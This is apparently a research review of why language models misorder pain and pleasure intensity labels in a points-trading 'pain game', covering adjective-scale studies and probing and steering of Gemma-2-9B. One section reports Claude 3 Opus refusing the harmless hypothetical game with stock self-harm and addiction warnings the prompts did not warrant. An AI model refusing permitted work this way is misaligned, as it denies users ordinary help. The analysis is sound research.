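Newer models do better with intensifiers. Gao, Ding and Liu (2025), in *MASP*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8b, which had both played the pain game. A typical question stated that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, then asked whether it followed that a plant of some other height was "extremely tall" or "slightly tall". People and models both applied a stricter standard to "extremely tall" than to "tall". The pattern was similar for "short", where "extremely" lowers the height described, just as it lowers the intensity described by "mild". Models of that generation are therefore unlikely to have a general problem with intensifiers. However, Gao and colleagues did not test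 Command R+, and judging a plant's height differs from choosing whether to accept pain.

If the intensifier causes the reversals, replacing "extremely mild" with "barely noticeable" should remove the bump at the weak end, and adding an intensifier to "excruciating" should make Command R+ avoid the pain again, even though the phrase sounds odd. But "barely" weakens the adjective it modifies, and Gao and colleagues found that models misread such words. People most readily called a plant "relatively tall" at a middling height, around 110 cm, whereas the models accepted the phrase more readily the taller the plant was. Testing "faint" as well would help avoid this problem.

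### Safety training reacts to certain phrases

Claude 3 Opus refused to play when the pain was "extremely intense", declining to encourage "acts involving self-harm or pain, even hypothetically". In the pleasure game, its stated concern was endorsing "the use of addictive substances or behaviors". The prompts mention neither self-harm nor addiction, so the model seems to have matched them to a kind of request it had learned to decline. Both replies end with "I hope you understand", which makes them look like stock refusals.

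Such training could make a model sensitive to some phrases but not to others of similar strength. "Extremely intense pleasure" might resemble text about drugs, while "exhilarating pleasure" might resemble text about skiing. Refusals could then fall at the top label even if the model ranks the labels correctly. More generally, *Investigating Linguistic Steering* reports that a few adjectives in a prompt can disproportionately affect how well models answer exam questions, and that these effects differ between models.

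To test this, researchers could collect several phrases that people rate as equally strong and compare the refusal rates. If this explanation is right, the rates should differ widely across phrases and stay low when the same strength is given as a number, as they did for Claude 3 Opus.

Safety training is a natural explanation for refusals, and it might also explain why GPT-4o held back from "exhilarating" pleasure. It does not explain Command R+'s behavior at "excruciating" pain, because that model never refused, and caution should have led it away from the pain.

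### Figurative and approving uses

People use "excruciating" for things that involve little pain, such as excruciating detail or an excruciating dinner party. "Exhilarating" usually expresses approval, but it can also suggest speed or danger. A model trained on many such uses may associate these words with more than a position on an intensity scale.

In a recent example, Tabach told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend more time on innovation, varying the word before "more". The model's median allocation to innovation was 50% of the architects' time for "slightly more" but 45% for "moderately more". Tabach suggests that the model took "moderately" as a call for restraint.

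The evidence on figurative language is less favourable. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compared how strongly people and models associate words with each sense. People gave "toughly" a low rating for touch, probably because they use it figuratively. The models gave it a high rating, and one model's explanation was that "tough" is often associated with textures. At least in this case, the models' ratings were closer to the literal meaning than people's were. It would be surprising if a model that links "toughly" to texture failed to link "excruciating pain" to pain.

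The natural test is to change only the top label. "Agonising", "unbearable" or "the worst imaginable" could replace "excruciating", and "blissful" or "ecstatic" could replace "exhilarating". If the original words cause the reversals, the replacements should give different results. Trying several is better because some also have figurative uses, as in "an agonising decision".

### The model knows the order but does not use it

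A model that must answer with one digit has to identify the strength of the label, weigh the feeling against the point and choose an option without writing down any intermediate steps. It might rank "excruciating" correctly when asked and still fail to use that knowledge when choosing.

Liu and colleagues found something similar in DeBERTa. They trained it further on 6,000 questions about the basic meaning of adjectives, such as whether a gigantic rod is also big. It then did better on some kinds of question left out of the training, including ones that tested weakening adverbs and gave explicit measurements. Liu and colleagues infer that the model may already have had the relevant knowledge but needed training to apply it. The extra training may instead have taught it something new. The model still failed the untrained tests when the questions contained no measurements.

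There is also some evidence that GPT-4o can judge the strength of emotional language. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between GPT-4o's ratings of how stirring images were and human ratings, with similar results for words. But a model can achieve a high correlation across varied items without being able to order the two strongest labels on a scale.

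If the model knows the order of the intensity labels but fails to use it, letting the model reason before it answers should shrink the reversals. A model that doesn't know the order should improve much less, and might write the wrong order in its reasoning. Some replies in the pain game contained reasoning despite the instruction, but comparing them with the one-digit replies would be a weak first test, because the model itself determined when to reason. A better experiment would require reasoning in half the runs and count refusals separately, since a longer answer also gives the model more room to object.

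### The scale is at fault

All the explanations so far assume that the researchers' order is right. If people don't agree that an exhilarating pleasure is stronger than an extremely intense one, a model that disagrees has not made a mistake. People are also less consistent about modifiers than the scale implies. *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition* (2017) reports human ratings in which most adverbs of degree only slightly changed how positive or negative a word seemed, and some worked in both directions. "Certainly" made "important" more positive by 0.21 points but "hope" less positive by 0.31. However, "extremely" significantly strengthened negative words, so people's inconsistency is a weaker explanation for misreading "extremely intense pain".

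If the scale is faulty, people who rank the same labels and play the same game should give answers that dip where the models' answers do. Different models should also tend to reverse at the same label. They roughly did so at "exhilarating", but at "excruciating" pain Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept avoiding the painful option while Command R+ returned to it. Disagreement about the order of the top two labels also can't explain why Command R+ treated one of them like mild pain.

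### The valuation rises and then falls

A model could read every label correctly and still not choose the strongest pleasure. People might enjoy a pleasant evening but turn down a pleasure so intense that they would crave it afterwards. In the earlier notation, s would rise at every step, but the value attached to s would peak and then fall. Claude 3 Opus's remark about addiction fits this explanation and a trained reaction to certain phrases equally well.

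The two accounts make different predictions if the prompt adds that the pleasure is harmless and not addictive. If the model avoids strong pleasure because of its consequences, it should refuse less often. If particular words trigger the refusals, the refusals should continue, and mentioning addiction might make them more frequent.

If the models valued strong pleasures less than weaker ones, they should also have chosen them less often when the intensity was given as a number. But GPT-4o chose a pleasure of 10 out of 10 in 47 of 50 runs, and Command R+ chose it in all 50. The results for Claude 3 Opus are less clear. It chose option 1 in 16 of the 150 runs with pleasures of 8 to 10, compared with 4 of the 350 runs with weaker ones. Strong pleasure may have put it off, but that does not explain why it chose option 1 over option 3, which also avoids the pleasure and earns two more points.

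For pain, the account would require Command R+ to mind excruciating pain less than extremely intense pain while still always avoiding pain rated 10 out of 10.

### Predictions compared

| Explanation | Expected result when the model ranks the labels | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not know the order | It misplaces the label at which its choices reverse | Reasoning before answering helps little |
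| The intensifier misleads the model | It ranks "extremely mild" above "mild" | Replacing "extremely mild" with "barely noticeable" or "faint" removes the effect at the weak end |
| Safety training reacts to certain phrases | It can rank the labels correctly | Refusals vary between phrases of equal strength |
| Figurative or approving uses interfere | It may rank "excruciating" or "exhilarating" too low | Other top labels, such as "agonising" or "blissful", behave differently |
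| The model knows the order but does not use it | It ranks the labels correctly | Reasoning before answering reduces the reversals |
| The scale is at fault | It departs from the intended order where people do | People's choices dip at the same labels |
| The valuation rises and then falls | It ranks the labels correctly | The fall also appears with numbers, and calling the pleasure harmless reduces it |

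## Tests of whether models can put intensity words in order

Researchers can test whether a model knows the order of intensity words by giving it sets such as "warm" and "hot", or "good", "great" and "awesome", and comparing its ranking with a human one. These tests need no game or points. Several groups have run them since 2020, nearly always with everyday adjectives rather than pain words.

### Human rankings to test against

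Most of the tests use the same three datasets. De Melo and Bansal (2013) took adjectives from WordNet, a dictionary database, and two native English speakers marked which word in each pair was stronger. Cocos and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers decide which adjectives belong together and then rank them. Wilkinson and Oates (2016), in *A Gold Standard for Scalar Adjectives*, gave crowd workers a few seed words, such as "huge", "small" and "microscopic", and asked for similar ones. Ordering the collected words produced 12 scales.

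Researchers usually split a scale at its neutral point. For example, the scale from "horrible" to "awesome" becomes two half-scales, "bad" to "horrible" and "good" to "awesome", each running from ordinary to extreme.

| Dataset | Half-scales | Word pairs | Half-scales with ties | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Melo and Bansal | 87 | 548 | 44% | soft, quiet, inaudible, silent |
| Cocos and colleagues | 79 | 330 | 30% | fine, remarkable, spectacular |
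| Wilkinson and Oates | 21 | 61 | none | damp, moist, wet |

The usual score is pairwise accuracy, the share of word pairs on which the model agrees with the human ranking about which word is stronger or whether they are equal. Random guessing gets about 50% when there are no ties. A score of 100% is unrealistic because some of the human rankings are debatable. For example, Wilkinson and Oates rank "big", "large", "enormous", "huge" and "gigantic" from weakest to strongest, but many English speakers would swap "enormous" and "huge".

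Half-scales could also mislead a researcher working with pain labels. "Microscopic" is more extreme than "small" but means a smaller size. Similarly, "extremely mild" is more extreme than "mild" but means less pain, so a test that measures extremeness could rank it above "mild" even if the model understands both.

### An intensity direction in BERT

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, looked for the order inside BERT, the early model that fills in missing words. BERT represents each word in a sentence as a vector, which is a list of numbers. They tested whether one direction among these vectors corresponds to intensity:

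1. For each half-scale, they chose ten sentences in which any of its adjectives would fit and put each adjective into each sentence.
2. They ran the sentences through BERT and recorded the adjective's vector.
3. They subtracted the vector of the mildest word from that of the strongest, for example "pretty" from "gorgeous". The average of these differences over all sentences and half-scales is the intensity direction.
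4. They ranked the adjectives of a different dataset by how closely their vectors pointed in that direction.

An invented example with three numbers per word shows why this can work. Suppose the numbers stand for beauty, temperature and strength, with pretty = (4, 0, 1) and gorgeous = (4, 0, 4). Then the intensity direction is

d = gorgeous − pretty = (0, 0, 3)

The beauty that the words share cancels out and only strength remains. To see how closely another word a points in this direction, we take the cosine of the angle between them,

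cos(a, d) = (a · d) / (|a| |d|)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Let warm = (0, 4, 1), hot = (0, 4, 2) and scalding = (0, 4, 5). Their cosines are 0.24, 0.45 and 0.78, so the method ranks the temperature words correctly with a direction it took from words about beauty. BERT's real vectors have 768 numbers without such neat meanings, and the shared part cancels only roughly.

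At its best, the method got 65% of the pairs right on de Melo and Bansal's data, 74% on Cocos and colleagues' and 93% on Wilkinson and Oates's. Garí Soler and Apidianaki attribute the low score on de Melo and Bansal's data to ties, which the method can't predict because two cosines are almost never equal. That may be part of the reason, but pairwise accuracy fell slightly when they counted near-equal scores as ties.

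Some of this success could come from word frequency. The weakest word is more common than the strongest in 75% of the half-scales, and always calling the rarer word stronger scores 58%, 61% and 75% on the three datasets. This shortcut would fail on the pain game's scale, because "extremely mild" describes weaker pain than "mild" but has to be rarer, since every use of the phrase contains the word. A good score on single adjectives therefore doesn't show that a model can handle intensifiers.

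A single pair of words was enough to find a useful direction. Subtracting the vector for "good" from the vector for "awesome" gave a direction that scored up to 66% on de Melo and Bansal's data and 71% on Cocos and colleagues', while subtracting "bad" from "horrible" gave one that scored at most 61% and 66%. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suspect that BERT has better vectors for "good" and "awesome" because they are more common, but they add that this doesn't explain why an older kind of word vector did better with the negative pair. A direction that works for words of praise may work less well for words that describe pain.

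### GPT-4 and the order of adjectives

Researchers outside OpenAI can't read GPT-4's vectors, so they have to judge it by its replies. The simplest method is to ask which of two words is stronger. Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) tested this less directly in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics*, by asking GPT-4 which of two phrases, such as "not just good but awesome" and "not just awesome but good", is more natural. They let it answer "none" if both were equally unnatural. Someone who knows that "awesome" is stronger than "good" will prefer the first phrase.

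They also tested seven open models: two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5, plus Falcon-7B-instruct. For these models, they compared the perplexity of the two phrases, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to the model. A model gets the pair right if "good but not awesome" has a lower perplexity than "awesome but not good". Stern's search of the pain forums used the same kind of phrase.

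Lin and colleagues could also examine the vectors in BERT and RoBERTa. They changed the earlier method by giving each model all the words of a half-scale in one string, such as "good great wonderful awesome", and averaging over ten shuffled orders.

The table shows pairwise accuracy for some of these tests. The perplexity rows use the wording that did best on the other two datasets, because choosing the wording on the test data inflates accuracy. Flan-T5-xl, for example, gets 87% on Wilkinson and Oates's data with the best wording for that dataset, but 75% with the wording chosen on the other two.

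| Test | De Melo and Bansal | Cocos and colleagues | Wilkinson and Oates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer word is stronger | 58% | 61% | 75% |
| BERT-base, vectors from sentences | 65% | 74% | 93% |
| RoBERTa-large, vectors from word strings | 66% | 75% | 93% |
| RoBERTa-large, perplexity of phrases | 51% | 56% | 72% |
| Flan-T5-xl, perplexity of phrases | 65% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-4, choice between phrases | 67% | 74% | 85% |

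Lin and colleagues conclude that the models encode rich information about intensity because the models outperformed a baseline that counted the same phrases in Google's collection of books. But that baseline scored only 22% to 44%, presumably because many of the phrases never occur in the books. Word frequency is a harder baseline to beat, and of the models judged by phrases, only GPT-4 clearly beat it on all three datasets. On Wilkinson and Oates's data, GPT-4 led by only six pairs, with 52 of 61 correct compared with 46 for word frequency.

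RoBERTa-large did much better when the researchers read the order of the words from its vectors than when they compared the probabilities it gave to phrases. The model seems to contain information about the order that those probabilities don't fully reflect. Failing one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a model has no such information.

RoBERTa-large's score on Cocos and colleagues' data rose from 68% to 75% when the model saw the competing words together in a string. Lin and colleagues compare this to findings that people notice differences in strength more easily when they see both words. In the pain game, the model sees one label at a time, so a test that shows two labels side by side may overestimate how well the model distinguishes them in the game.

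A model also has to recognise that two words belong on the same scale. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 for five words that could follow phrases like "warm or even", its answers included another word from the same half-scale for 27% to 54% of the adjectives, depending on the dataset. These figures may be low partly because the word lists are short, and a sensible word that isn't on the list counts as a miss.

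### Scalar inference

People also use the order of intensity words to infer what a speaker thinks. Suppose Mary says that a film is good. Her statement is literally true even if the film is excellent, because an excellent film is also good. But a listener may reason that Mary could just as easily have said "excellent", and would have if she thought it was. The listener then infers that she doesn't think the film is excellent.

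The inference from "good" to "not excellent" is a scalar inference, or scalar implicature. It goes beyond the literal meaning, so the speaker can cancel it without contradiction, as in "It's good. In fact, it's excellent." By contrast, "It's excellent, but it isn't good" sounds contradictory.

Verbal pain scales depend on this inference. Stern notes that when a patient picks one adjective, clinicians assume that the patient is ruling out the stronger ones in the same category. Without the inference, a patient who reports "intense" pain might also be in excruciating pain. A model that reads labels literally could likewise leave open that pain described as "intense" is excruciating. The two labels would then seem closer together than the researcher intended, but this alone wouldn't reverse their order.

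People readily infer "not all" from "some", but they infer "not hot" from "warm" less often. Linguists call this variation between word pairs scalar diversity. According to Lin and colleagues, "likely" tends to suggest "not certain", while "good" doesn't tend to suggest "not excellent". A model that always drew such inferences would therefore differ from people, as would a model that never drew them.

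### Does knowing the order go with drawing the inference?

Lin and colleagues tested this with 152 adjective pairs from three earlier studies, each with answers from about 40 people. A typical question says that Mary called a problem hard, then asks whether she thinks it is not unsolvable. They counted "yes" as the human answer if at least half of the participants gave it, which happened for 37 pairs. A model that always answered "no" would therefore be right 76% of the time.

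To avoid rewarding this, they used macro F1, which weights performance on the "yes" and "no" cases equally. A perfect score is 1, and always answering "no" would score about 0.43 on average. The table compares these scores with each model's accuracy at ordering, averaged over the three adjective datasets. For the open models, the wordings were again chosen elsewhere.

| Model | Ordering adjectives (accuracy) | Scalar inference (macro F1) |
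|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 0.70 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 67% | 0.78 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 64% | 0.82 |
| Falcon-7B-instruct | 54% | 0.46 |

GPT-4 was the best at ordering but agreed with people about the inference less than the much smaller Flan-T5 models did. On the inference, it did about as well as a simple statistical baseline (0.71), which predicted the answer from how strongly the context suggested the stronger word. Lin and colleagues conclude that knowing the order doesn't guarantee human-like use of the inference. GPT-4's result is a clear example, but four models are too few to show how the two abilities are related in general.

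GPT-4 answered "no" to at least 90% of the questions. When Lin and colleagues let it explain its answer about "likely" and "certain", it replied that "likely" suggests a high probability but doesn't rule out certainty. That is literally correct, and it would be hard to give this answer without treating "certain" as the stronger word. The model departed from how people usually interpret such remarks, but not by putting the words in the wrong order.

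Earlier models may have failed at a more basic step, telling weaker adjectives from stronger ones. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) tested scalar inferences with six kinds of words, including adjectives such as "good" and "excellent". Lin and colleagues summarise its results as showing that BERT treats adjectives on the same scale as synonyms. If so, BERT would have no stronger word to rule out when given "good".

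### How the question changes the result

Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested scalar inference on 60 word pairs, each in 100 sentences. The models were three small versions each of Flan-T5 and Qwen2, which were already dated when the study appeared. Cho measured the probability each model assigned to "The movie is not excellent" after "The movie is good", then asked the model directly whether the second sentence follows from the first. The two measures were weakly correlated at best, with correlations between about −0.15 and 0.27.

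The Qwen2 models' answers also depended on the form of the question. When the models judged one conclusion at a time, their answers varied across word pairs, as people's do. When they had to choose between two conclusions, they scored close to 100% in several cases, but in eight of nine combinations of model size and prompt, they gave practically the same answer for every word pair.

Cho takes this as a sign that high accuracy in the comparison task doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. The prompts also suggest a simpler explanation, because the conclusion counted as correct was always option 1. A model with a preference for "1" would get a perfect score without understanding either sentence. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in their ordering test by shuffling the options.

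*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) found another way that models can pass a test without understanding the words in it. Gemma 3 27B matched people's perfect score on inferences from "some" to "not all". But Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B also got all of these questions right when the researchers removed the sentence containing "some". Those two models must have used expectations about which answer was likely, so a perfect score on these questions is little evidence of how a model interprets "some".

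Even a model that really draws the inference every time would miss the differences between word pairs. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) makes this criticism of methods that push models towards the non-literal reading for every word pair.

### Using the order without a request for it

A model that ranks the pain labels correctly when asked may still not use their order in the game, where that order is never mentioned. Two studies used tasks where the order of intensity words matters but the question is about something else.

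Garí Soler and Apidianaki used BERT's adjective rankings to interpret indirect answers. If someone asks "Was it a good ad?" and the reply is "It was a great ad", the answer is yes, because "great" is at least as strong as "good". Their best version got 91 of 123 such questions right, compared with 85 for always answering yes. The researchers wrote a rule that chose each answer by comparing the two adjectives' scores, so the result shows that the ranking is useful to a program, not that BERT itself uses it.

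*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing how models use these words. The researchers put adjectives from four of Wilkinson and Oates's scales into sentences like "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one". "Let alone" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift. A model that understands this should assign a higher probability to "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" than to the same sentence with "harder".

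General knowledge about rocks would produce that preference anyway. Scivetti and colleagues therefore also tested each item with "or" in place of "let alone", and counted it as correct only if the preference was stronger with "let alone". They tested 36 open models on "let alone" and three similar expressions, such as "much less". Models with fewer than about 400 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, mostly scored at chance. Most larger models did better than chance, and a few scored above 90%.

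The researchers also tested three of the best models on sentences with the adjectives reversed. For example, "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies, oddly, that the tiny rock is harder to lift. Pythia-12b's predictions still tended to shift the way the sentence implied, though it did better when the sentence made sense. The smaller Ettin models, from 2025, relied more on what is normally true of rocks.

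This is better evidence than a sorted list that the model can use the order of the adjectives, since it is never asked which one is stronger. But "let alone" signals a comparison, and the model only has to predict a sentence about rocks, whereas in the pain game it has to give up something it is trying to get.

### Newer models and pain words

None of these studies reports a ranking of the pain game's eight labels. Their datasets contain mostly single adjectives, with no phrases like "extremely mild" to compare with "mild". They also don't show whether a model would rank "excruciating" above "extremely intense". Lin and colleagues left out one of the phrases used in earlier work because it puts "very" before an adjective, and extreme adjectives such as "terrific" don't take "very". "Excruciating" seems to be one of these adjectives.

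Gao and colleagues published the closest test of a phrase like "extremely mild", in which they gave GPT-4o and other models questions about plants. Their dataset of more than 80,000 questions also covers negated phrases, such as "not very long", but it tests what a phrase implies about a measurement rather than whether models can rank labels.

Other studies of newer models compare their word ratings with people's. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* found that GPT-4o matched people less closely on how stirring words are (a correlation of 0.79) than on how pleasant they are (0.90), although stirring is the closer of the two to intensity. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were among the models closest to human word ratings overall.

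*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared ratings of sentences with "even" and "only", two words that place something on a scale. People rated the "even" sentences 2.07 on average and the "only" sentences 4.31. The model's averages were 1.41 and 5.00, a wider gap in the same direction. The difference remained when the researchers reversed the response scale, so a simple preference for one end of the scale is unlikely to explain it.

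GPT-4 could order most everyday adjectives by intensity in 2023, so a leading model of 2026 can probably sort eight pain labels. But that is a guess from related evidence, and these datasets leave out the two comparisons most in doubt, which are at the top of the scale and among the "mild" labels.

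## What internal activations show about pain labels

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) gave the pain game to Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model with public weights, and examined its activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and replying. A model's activations may encode the order of the labels even if its choices don't reflect it. Gemma is a good model for testing this because its choices hardly varied with intensity.

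### Gemma's choices

The experiment used the original game's prompts and scales, with 50 runs at each intensity. When the prompt didn't mention pain or pleasure, Gemma chose the option with the most points in all 50 runs. The table shows its choices in the other four versions, excluding a few replies that didn't contain one clear digit. As before, option 3 earns the most points. Any pain comes with option 3, and any pleasure comes with option 2.

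| Feeling | Valid runs | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain, numbers | 498 | 4 | 494 | 0 |
| Pain, words | 399 | 4 | 393 | 2 |
| Pleasure, numbers | 497 | 7 | 486 | 4 |
| Pleasure, words | 400 | 2 | 1 | 397 |

Bianco and Shiller don't break these counts down by intensity, but the totals leave little room for a trend. Gemma almost always avoided the pain. With numeric labels, it chose the pleasure in 98% of valid runs. Even if all the exceptions were at one intensity, it chose the pleasure in at least 36 of the 50 runs there. With verbal labels, it chose the pleasure in one of 400 runs.

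Gemma therefore gave up a point for a pleasure of 1 out of 10 but not for an "exhilarating" one. The format of the sentence probably mattered more than the strength of the pleasure. If strength alone decided the choice, all eight verbal labels would have to rank below 1 out of 10, which is hard to believe. The numeric prompt may also have been worded oddly. The paper describes the pleasure prompts as the pain prompts with "pleasure" in place of "pain", which, taken literally, would define 10 as the worst pleasure imaginable.

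On the verbal scales, Gemma's responses were flat, much like Gemini 1.5 Pro's in the original game. Flat responses can't contain a reversal, so they don't show whether Gemma misreads "excruciating".

### Reading the labels with probes

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, 42 in Gemma-2-9B, and each block updates them in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP transforms each token's vector separately. The vector at the last token determines the first token of the reply, which in this game is the digit.

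A probe is a simple statistical model that reads a property from one of these vectors. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a weight and adds up the results:

prediction = w · h + b

Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the predictions match the property as closely as possible. If the predictions match well, the property is decodable, meaning a simple calculation can recover it from the activations.

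Bianco and Shiller probed the first 16 blocks. In each block, they examined the vector entering it, the attention output, the MLP output and the vector leaving it, first at the last token and then at each of the last five tokens.

The probes perfectly separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts by the second block. To see how much of this came from wording alone, the researchers also fitted a model to word counts. They compared the two using AUC, the probability that a model scores a random pleasure prompt above a random pain prompt. The probes scored 1.00 and the word-count model scored 0.26, or 0.74 if its scores are reversed.

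But a word-count baseline should also score 1.00, because half of the prompts contain "pain" and the other half "pleasure". Its score below 0.5 suggests that the baseline was faulty or was tested on prompts outside its training data. Either way, the low score doesn't show that the probes detect anything beyond the words. Bianco and Shiller accept that the perfect separation could come from surface wording.

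The best probes at the last token explained 64% to 83% of the variance in numeric intensity, depending on the kind of vector and on whether the prompt described pain or pleasure. For the verbal labels, the table shows the best Spearman correlation between the probe's predictions and the labels' ranks for each kind of vector. A correlation of 1 means the two orderings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite.

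| Vector | Pain, last token | Pain, last five tokens | Pleasure, last token | Pleasure, last five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering the block | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Leaving the block | 0.714 | 0.762 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Attention output | 0.738 | 0.833 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| MLP output | 0.738 | 0.762 | 0.833 | 0.857 |

Gemma's activations appear to contain much of the intended order, but its choices do not reflect it. This is possible, since the extra point may outweigh every pleasure on the list. It is less clear whether the correlations show that Gemma interprets the labels correctly.

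### How much the correlations show

For n labels without ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a label's two ranks. With eight labels this becomes ρ = 1 − Σd²/84. Every correlation in the table fits, with Σd² equal to 24, 22, 20, 14 or 12. For example, 1 − 24/84 is 0.714. Each value therefore almost certainly describes a single ranking of eight labels. The 50 runs per label add nothing here, because the same prompt produces the same activations each time.

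With so few labels, a high correlation can hide the very mistakes that matter. These are the correlations that some invented misreadings would produce:

| Misreading | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| "Excruciating" falls just below "very intense" | 0.93 |
| The three "mild" labels are in reverse order | 0.90 |
| "Excruciating" falls just below "intense" | 0.86 |
| "Excruciating" falls just below "moderate" | 0.76 |
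| Only the words "mild" and "intense" count, and the other two labels tie between them | 0.76 |

The first misreading would be enough to explain why Command R+ accepted excruciating pain, yet this misreading has a higher correlation than any Bianco and Shiller found. The last misreading describes a crude keyword detector with no information about what "excruciating" means, and its correlation is higher than that of the pain probes at the last token. Bianco and Shiller don't report where the probes placed each label, so we can't tell whether "excruciating" ranked highest.

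The pain result could also be due to chance. A random ordering of eight labels reaches 0.714 about 3% of the time, but each figure for the last token is the best of 16 blocks. If the blocks were independent, at least one would reach 0.714 by chance more than a third of the time. The actual probability is lower because neighbouring blocks have similar activations, but searching five token positions raises it. The pleasure result is stronger, since a random ordering reaches 0.857 about 0.5% of the time, and the best of 16 independent blocks would reach it about 8% of the time.

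These calculations assume that the probe wasn't fitted to the ranks it had to predict. Bianco and Shiller fitted and scored their probes on the same prompts. With thousands of numbers per vector and only eight labels, a linear probe can usually reproduce any order, even a nonsensical one. A probe fitted directly to the ranks could therefore easily score close to 1, although a strong penalty on large weights could lower the score.

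The paper doesn't explain how the researchers fitted the probe for the verbal labels, only that the correlation compares "linear predictions" with the ranks. They probably didn't train the probe on numeric prompts and then apply it to words, since they suggest that test as future work. If they had, the correlation of 0.71 would be fairly impressive, because Gemma would be representing "intense" and "7 out of 10" in a similar way.

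The results also seem to contain an error. The vector leaving one block is the one that enters the next, so the first two rows of the correlation table should nearly always agree. But for pain labels across five tokens, the best value is 0.762 for vectors leaving a block and 0.714 for vectors entering one. The 0.762 comes from the third block, so the vector entering the fourth should also have scored 0.762.

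The pain correlations at the last token peaked in the second to fourth blocks. Bianco and Shiller suggest that early blocks pick up cues from the words themselves, which would also fit the keyword detector. A word-count baseline for intensity would test this, but the paper reports one only for telling pain from pleasure. Another useful check would be to fit the probe to seven labels and see where it places the eighth. If a probe fitted without "excruciating" still placed it above "extremely intense", that would be much better evidence that Gemma represents the order.

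### Steering the choice

A probe shows that information is available, but not that it affects the reply. To test for an effect, researchers can change the activations while the model is running. In steering, they add a vector v to the activation,

h ← h + εv

where ε sets the size and direction of the push. Bianco and Shiller subtracted the average activation for pain prompts from the average for pleasure prompts and scaled the difference to length 1. A positive ε therefore pushes towards pleasure and a negative one towards pain. They tried values from −200 to 200.

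They measured the effect on the margin, which is the model's score for answering "2" minus its score for "3". At margin m, the model picks "2" over "3" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The table shows the lowest and highest margins, with this probability in brackets.

| Steering | Lowest margin | No steering | Highest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus pain, vector leaving block 15 | −0.31 (42%) | 1.25 (78%) | 2.19 (90%) |
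| Pleasure minus pain, attention output of block 14 | −0.94 (28%) | 1.25 (78%) | 3.25 (96%) |
| Direction that directly favours "2" over "3" | −57.9 (0%) | 1.25 (78%) | 51.1 (100%) |

The last row checks that the method works, since that direction must change the margin. The pleasure direction had a much weaker effect, with almost none for small pushes. Large pushes can take activations outside their normal range, so a response to them is weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily decides. In block 13, pushing towards pleasure had the opposite effect and made Gemma less likely to choose 2.

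Removing the pleasure direction from the vector leaving block 15 lowered the margin only from 1.25 to 1.125. Replacing that vector with the average for pain or pleasure prompts changed nothing. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the relevant information is spread over many parts of the model, so changing one part has little effect. Alternatively, the model may make little use of this direction. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, partly because the study examined only the first 16 of 42 blocks. The blocks it calls late are about a third of the way through the model.

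The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. Steering Gemma towards pain made it less likely to choose 2. That makes sense in the pleasure game, where 2 brings the pleasure. In the pain game, however, 2 avoids the pain, so a model that registered more pain should have chosen it more often. The steering results average across the prompts, so they don't show what happened in each game.

The main limitation for intensity labels is that Bianco and Shiller steered Gemma along a direction from pain to pleasure, never along one from weak to strong. Their experiments therefore don't test whether Gemma uses information about intensity when it chooses.

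### Information that is present but unused

Other research shows that decoding information from a model doesn't establish how much the model uses it. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). A probe could read how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions the probe used didn't reduce accuracy on those versions. But blocking attention from closing brackets to their opening partners reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. Further tests suggested that information about nesting helps direct this attention, so the model may still make some use of it.

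Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a less extreme version of this in Gemma-2-9B, the model that played the pain game. They told the model to give false answers to true-or-false questions and examined a probe that reads truth from its activations. They split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked them by how closely they matched the probe's direction, then by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

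Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the answer to 13% of the statements. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, compared with 1% for random features. The features most important to the probe therefore had some influence on the answers, but a feature's importance to the probe poorly predicted its importance to the model.

A failed probe isn't conclusive either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Replacing middle-layer activations changed the models' counts, even though probes could recover little about the number of objects from those activations.

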